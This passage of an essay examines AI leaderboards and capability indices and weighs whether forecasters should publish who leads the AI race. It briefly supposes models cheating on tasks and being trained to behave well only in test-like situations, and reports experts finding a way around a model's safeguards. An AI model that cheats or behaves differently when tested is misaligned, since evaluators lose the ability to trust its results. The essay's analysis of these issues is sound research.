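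Developers also receive data from Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that this test is weak evidence about human votes because it has only 500 questions and an AI model marks it. LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9 percent, not 8.8. Singh and colleagues counted about 9 percent for fully open-source models and another 30 percent for models with downloadable weights, so the disagreement over this share is mostly about what "open" means.

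Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. They asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions. Arena still lets developers test several versions privately, but it marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. This reduces the effect of luck on the released model's score, but the scores of the failed versions remain hidden. Willison had argued that those scores would help people judge how well a developer builds useful models.

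### Combining many tests

Epoch AI's index combines 41 tests. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each test. The model's expected score on the test is then

1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the test's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Models at 145 and 150 on the index should score 48 and 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, but 49 and 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope. A journalist could therefore report the same difference in capability as 24 percentage points or 10, depending on the test.

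In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on this index with 161 points, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani quoted a post saying that Claude Fable 5 had dethroned GPT-5.5 Pro. In a table that Epoch AI published soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 Pro led again, by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so a model's score can change even when the model has no new results.

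The margins of error in that table run from about 158 to 169 for Fable 5 and from 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a one-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress, while each margin covers more than nine months of progress. The margins probably exaggerate the doubt about which model is ahead, because the models share many tests and an error in a test's estimated difficulty affects both scores. The margins are also uncertain. Two of Epoch AI's tables give OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, but its margin is 3 points wide in one and 9 in the other.

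METR, a research group, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes 50% of the time. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the margin for Fable 5 covers more than a fourfold range in task length.

Artificial Analysis, a company that sells subscriptions to AI developers and other businesses, publishes a weighted average of scores on nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. AI models mark several of the tests, and some of these models come from developers in the ranking. To reduce bias, some tests use models from three developers as judges.

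Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the January version cut the top score from 73 to 50. Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch in June, 60 on a new version Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a week later, and 62 in September after a change of graders. Its lead over GPT-5.5 stayed at about 5 points through the June revision, so the gap between two systems can stay the same even when their new scores can't be compared with their old ones.

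Small gaps in index scores still mean little. One science test in the current version has 70 tasks and counts for 15 percent of the index, so a model that solves seven more tasks gains 1.5 points. Artificial Analysis reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that the top three models in July came from three developers and were within 3 points of each other.

### When test conditions decide who is ahead

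Which model ranks first can depend on the test setup, meaning the tools and instructions each model gets. Suppose one model scores 95 percent with a setup adapted for it and 70 percent with the standard setup, while a rival scores 80 percent with the standard setup. The first model leads by 15 points if each developer's best score counts, but trails by 10 if both use the standard setup.

Safety measures can also change a ranking. Fable 5 refuses some requests, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older model's answers counted, but fell significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because a data-retention rule would have exposed its private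 questions. Test questions can also be faulty. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes Epoch AI's corrections to a leading mathematics test.

Rankings also lag behind what developers have built. At a rate of 14 points a year, scores on Epoch AI's index would rise about 4.5 points in the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release, which is more than the gap between many leading rivals. Epoch AI's table lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematics as unreleased, with no score. A developer that releases quickly can appear to be ahead of one that spends longer on safety tests, even if their best models are equally capable.

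Government evaluators can test some models before the public can. The American comparisons of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, described earlier, rank countries as well as models. Some other government tests check for a particular weakness without ranking anyone. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It then released the model, but the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

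### Ranking how models behave

A ranking could also compare how models behave, such as how often they cheat on a task. Suppose one developer's best model cheats in 5 percent of runs and its cheaper model in 60 percent, while a rival's best model cheats in 2 percent. The first developer's two models differ far more than the two best models do, so a ranking of companies would hide most of the variation.

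A ranking like this could encourage developers to compete on safety. OpenAI already advertises alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developer intends. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as the most intelligent and aligned in the world. But developers could also train models to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests.

### Who acts on the comparisons

Developers' reactions to rankings are most visible in release dates. A Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained first place the next day. Because a leading model takes longer than a day to develop, Singh and colleagues infer that developers were testing several versions at once. The ranking may have influenced which version Google released and when, but the research was already finished.

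Later launches have also come close together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and four developers launched leading models within eight days that July. Developers may time releases to draw attention away from a rival, but they release models so often that some launches will coincide by chance.

Developers quote comparisons selectively. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of ARC-AGI. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, though it made large gains on a separate coding index. A score in a launch announcement is evidence that the developer expects customers to care about it, but doesn't show that the developer worked harder because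 of a rival's score.

Meta's 27 private entries are better evidence that a ranking can lead companies to put in work, because preparing and testing versions takes staff time. But that work may have gone into pleasing voters rather than improving the model overall. If so, a higher score would make Meta look closer to the leader than it was.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic used a version of Epoch AI's index in its safety evaluations of Mythos Preview. Anthropic added many private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as *Epoch AI* notes. It used the index to track progress over time, which is different from changing its safety work because a rival had moved up.

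Investors' reactions are harder to link to a ranking. Nvidia's shares fell a week after DeepSeek published R1's test results, so the scores alone cannot explain the timing. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* cites an estimated American lead of about seven months in arguing for keeping export controls on chips. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models also cited estimates of the lead in their report. Like R1's scores, these estimates may not explain the response, because supporters of a policy may be citing them to support a conclusion they had already reached.

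Evidence is missing on how rankings affect research effort and safety testing inside the developers. Revisions to the indices could help researchers study this, because they can change a developer's rank without any change to the models. If developers that dropped in rank after a revision then moved staff or computing power from safety tests to capability research, the ranking itself would be the likely cause. Researchers would need internal records to check this, which developers rarely publish.

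## Whether to publish an estimate of who is ahead

A forecaster who estimates how far apart AI developers are must decide whether to publish the estimate, and there is little evidence of how developers respond to rankings. Withholding it has effects too, because rivals continue to act on their existing beliefs, which may be wrong. The forecaster also has more people to consider than a tournament organiser does. Officials, customers and people whom a disaster could harm may all need the estimate, whatever its effect on the race.

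### The case for silence

The main worry is that news of a close race could make the rivals work harder and take fewer precautions. In most of the patent races described earlier, firms work hardest when they are level. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a small visible lead skips almost all precautions to stay ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams would be safer if they knew less about where they stood.

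Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote that paper, explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) why a leader needs time to spare. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. If its lead is only three months, doing the safety work means giving up first place, perhaps to a less careful developer. If it wrongly believes it is nine months ahead, it will do the work anyway, but an accurate estimate might persuade it not to.

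The same example also supports publishing. A developer that is nine months ahead but thinks it is three months ahead may skip the safety work, and an accurate estimate would show that it has time. The effect of publishing an accurate estimate therefore depends on whether rivals are overestimating or underestimating each other. American officials overestimated their rival both in the race for the atomic bomb and during the missile gap. But rivals do not always make that mistake, since Bell and Gray each thought he was ahead.

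Bostrom judged that openness about AI capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society oversee AI and adapt to it but in some models makes the race worse. He did not recommend silence about capabilities. He objected more strongly to publishing code and research methods, which narrows the true gap by letting everyone use the same techniques. That objection does not apply to an estimate of who is ahead, because the estimate does not reveal any techniques.

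An estimate can also speed up a race by attracting money. *measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, makes this argument about METR's graph of time horizons, which have doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's measurements and called the performance of AI agents the exponential curve to bet on. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that chips would improve at a steady rate. Moore said in 2000 that chip companies invested enough to keep up with that rate because they expected to fall behind if they didn't.

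A reader of the essay replied that the graph could not have influenced the earlier models on it, because METR published it in March 2025. The trend did start without the graph, though the graph may have helped sustain it since. The essay's objection applies even to a publisher who ranks nobody, because investors were responding to the overall rate of progress.

### The case for publishing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argues for publishing such information, though he accepts that it can speed up AI progress. He wrote the essay at the request of ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. His admittedly wild guess was that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

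One of Christiano's reasons is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose publication speeds progress up by one day now but slows it by half a day later on. Christiano thinks a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is powerful, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments more reason to act. The half-day gained later would then make up for the day lost now. He considered a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, so the net effect could range from losing one day of preparation, at today's value, to gaining 0.8 days.

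Those figures were for AI agents, which Christiano thought had attracted too little investment in 2023. He expected less of the lost time to be recovered in areas that were already well funded. Agents now attract a lot of investment, so this part of his argument is weaker.

Christiano's point about who learns from the information has held up better. AI developers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Developers were also already working hard enough to run short of chips and trained researchers, which limits how much any news could speed them up. Christiano expected laws and company policies to respond more to clear evidence. A developer that underestimates its own model may also protect it too weakly against theft.

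Almost none of this requires ranking the companies. A hospital preparing for AI cyberattacks needs to know what the best model can do, but which company built it matters little. Christiano argues for publishing how capable the models are, while the strongest arguments for silence are about publishing who is ahead, so a forecaster can accept much of both.

Correcting a false belief about the gap between rivals requires information about their relative standing. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that public knowledge can keep rivals out of a dangerous race that they would enter only because they wrongly thought they were behind. They make an exception for highly decisive races.

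Secrecy can also concentrate power. Daniel Kokotajlo once thought that openness would lead to an intense race, but changed his mind in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that developers typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and expected them to keep the most important ones secret for longer. In that case, he thought, a few dozen people would judge whether the most powerful systems were safe, and a few executives and officials would decide what to do. He proposed that once developers reach certain scores, they should publish a leaderboard of their best internal results and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models.

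Kokotajlo now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that China's government will find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument applies better to governments than to companies. American developers probably know less about each other's unreleased models than Soviet spies knew about the bomb, so they could learn a lot from a leaderboard of internal results. Kokotajlo also expects developers to hide their progress, partly because they fear that competitors would race harder, which suggests that developers do not think everyone is already racing as hard as they can.

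### A break-even calculation

In the two-step patent race worked through earlier, total effort is 1.333 when both rivals are one step from the goal and 0.630 when one of them is a step ahead. For a rough calculation, I treat that one-step lead as a large lead and assume that total effort is 0.9 if nobody publishes an estimate. The 0.9 doesn't come from the race itself, because the firms in it always see the gap between them.

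If *p* is the chance of a tie, expected effort with publication is

1.333*p* + 0.630(1 − *p*) = 0.630 + 0.703*p*.

This exceeds 0.9 when *p* is more than 0.270/0.703, or 38 percent. A forecaster who wants to avoid speeding up the race should therefore publish if a tie is less likely than that, and otherwise stay silent.

The effect also has to be multiplied by the share of the estimate that rivals did not already know.

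| Chance of a tie | Expected effort if published | Change if all of it is news | Change if a quarter is news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.771 | −0.129 | −0.032 |
| 38% | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.052 | +0.152 | +0.038 |
| 80% | 1.192 | +0.292 | +0.073 |

How much rivals already know changes the size of publishing's effect on total effort, but not the break-even point. Developers can run most public tests themselves, so perhaps a tenth of the information in a ranking based on those tests would be new to them. With a 60 percent chance of a tie, publishing that ranking would raise total effort by less than 2 percent. If four-fifths of the information in a leaderboard of internal results were new to them, as it might be, publishing it would raise effort by about 13 percent. The public would learn something from either one, so publishing is easiest to justify when rivals know much more than the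 public does.

The break-even chance of 38 percent depends heavily on the assumption that effort under silence is 0.9. If that effort were 1.1, the break-even chance would be 67 percent. In Aoyagi's tournaments, with the simplest cost rule, contestants who hear nothing work at the average of the two effort levels, weighted by how likely they think each is. If the same held here, effort of 0.9 would mean that rivals put the chance of a tie at 38 percent. Publishing would then raise expected effort only if the forecaster had good reason to think a tie more likely than the rivals did.

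Rivals who are badly mistaken may be far from 0.9. If both wrongly believe they are level, their total effort is 1.333, and news of a large lead would cut it by 53 percent. In practice, effort could fall more slowly and by less, since the American missile build-up continued after officials learned that the missile gap was imaginary.

### When followers gamble, or effort does no harm

So far, extra effort has been a reason not to publish. If the rivals were racing to make a vaccine and speed did not make it less safe, extra effort would probably be welcome, and a more than 38 percent chance of a tie would be a reason to publish. If the extra effort neither helped nor harmed anyone else, the forecaster could decide on other grounds.

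The calculation also assumes that a follower who learns of a large gap slows down but stays as careful as before. The leader contributes 0.379 of the total effort of 0.630, and the follower contributes 0.251. Suppose the follower cuts its safety tests when it learns how far behind it is, so that each unit of its effort becomes 1.5 times as dangerous. The danger from a revealed lead is then 0.379 + 1.5 × 0.251 = 0.756, and the break-even chance of a tie falls from 38 to 25 percent. If each unit becomes more than about 2.1 times as dangerous, revealing a lead is more dangerous than publishing nothing, so publishing increases the danger whatever the chance of a tie.

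This is probably too pessimistic about publishing, because a follower who only suspects that it is behind may also gamble, and a leader who knows it is safely ahead can take more care. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' high-enmity example, the leader's extra care outweighed the follower's recklessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests the opposite for bitter rivals, because a follower who is fairly close may gamble on deploying early. A forecaster therefore needs to judge not only the size of the gap but also how much the follower would hate to lose and whether a gamble could still work.

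### Deciding before the result is known

If readers know that a forecaster always publishes large leads and withholds ties, they will take silence to mean a tie, so withholding the estimate does not hide it.

Suppose rivals are level 40 percent of the time. To hide ties, a forecaster publishes an estimate every month unless the rivals are level, but also misses one month in ten for lack of data. The forecaster then publishes nothing in 46 percent of months, 40 percent because the rivals are level and 6 percent because one is ahead but the data are missing. A rival who sees no estimate should put the chance of a tie at 40/46, or 87 percent, which is more than double the 40 percent they would otherwise assume.

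A forecaster who wants to keep ties secret must therefore withhold some leads too, and choose a publication rule before seeing the result. The break-even calculation applies to that choice, because *p* is then the chance of a tie across all the estimates the rule will cover. The simplest such rule is to publish on fixed dates in a fixed format, but the forecaster must then sometimes announce a tie at a bad moment.

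Evaluators who depend on companies for access have a similar problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and let each company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. With this arrangement, a company's absence from a report could mean that it never took part or that it withdrew because it disliked the findings. METR handled redactions better. It said it had noted any that were important to its conclusions, so readers did not have to guess what a gap meant, though METR alone judged which were important.

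### What to publish

A forecaster can also change what an estimate reveals, when, and to whom.

| Option | What favours it | What it costs | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Corrects false beliefs about the gap | Announces ties and makes chance differences look real | A developer that drops a place cuts its safety tests |
| Absolute capability without ranks | Helps governments and the public prepare | Leaves false beliefs about the gap in place and may attract investment | Developers or investors treat the trend as a target |
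| Broad bands | Hides the small gaps that invite shortcuts | Makes news of a move between bands | Developers rush releases to reach a higher band |
| Delay | Tells rivals less about their current positions | Makes warnings late and a joint slowdown harder to check | Readers treat an old gap as the current one |
| Private briefing | Lets officials plan without alerting rivals | Gives insiders an advantage and makes errors harder to catch | Selected figures leak, or officials misstate the findings |
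| Ranking on safety | Rewards care instead of speed | Rewards whatever graders can easily see | Grades rise but independent tests find no improvement |

The UK's AI Security Institute has used several of these. At first it shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. In May 2024, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), it published tests of five models, with colors in place of their names. In December 2025 it released combined results from two years of testing, and explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that the public needed such information because AI was advancing fast. By July 2026 it was naming models, and reported with its American counterpart that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cybersecurity.

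Colour names may hide the order from the wrong people, because a developer that knows its own score can find itself in the list and see how many others are ahead, while the public cannot tell which company is which. Combined results avoid this problem and still help people prepare. For example, the institute reported that AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from 9 percent in late 2023 to 50 percent two years later.

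Reporting the gap in broad bands works only if the bands are wide enough. If a forecaster reports only whether a follower is more or less than six months behind, a follower who is level and one who is five months behind receive the same report. But a follower who moves from 6.1 months behind to 5.9 appears to have made a large gain. The institute's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity differs from such a band because it reports the spread in the measurements and rules out a tie.

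A six-month delay would make a ranking almost useless to rivals, because the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about seven points in that time. That is more than the gap between the leading developers, so their order could easily have changed. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down together only if each quickly sees what the other is doing. A forecaster whose figures help developers check on one another should therefore publish them promptly.

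Briefing only officials is risky. Eisenhower kept the U-2 photographs secret, and public alarm then helped to drive the response to Sputnik. Bostrom describes a more general disagreement, in which some people expect better decisions if experts discuss advanced AI without much public involvement, while others think the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, executives and officials.

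An evaluator may also decline to rank companies for reasons that have little to do with racing. METR gave each company a private report and then published one on the whole industry, in which it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety. METR said this was one result of needing good relationships with the companies it studies. The public report was still more independent than some of its earlier ones, because the companies had no right to approve it. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also proposes measuring how much AI is speeding up each developer's own research. This would give readers information about a developer's speed that a ranking leaves out.

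A safety ranking is meant to make developers compete on something other than speed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Developers could improve some grades by writing better policies without changing how they build models, so a ranking should also include results that are harder to fake. It could include the time experts need to bypass a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The AI Security Institute found that this took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

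A low safety grade for one developer could also encourage its rivals to take more risks. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to make an unsafe move right after their rival made one. Publishing safety methods along with the grades would give low-ranked developers a way to improve, and Bostrom thinks sharing them is clearly good as long as it reveals little else.

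A forecaster who uses only public scores can name developers at little risk, because the developers can make the same estimate themselves. A forecaster who has seen internal results should usually publish what the best systems can do, on fixed dates and without ranks, and reveal the gap between developers only to correct a serious mistake about its size. The rule must include this exception from the start and cover both overestimates and underestimates of the gap. If the forecaster corrected rivals only when they thought the race was closer than it was, they could infer from the absence of a correction that it really was close.
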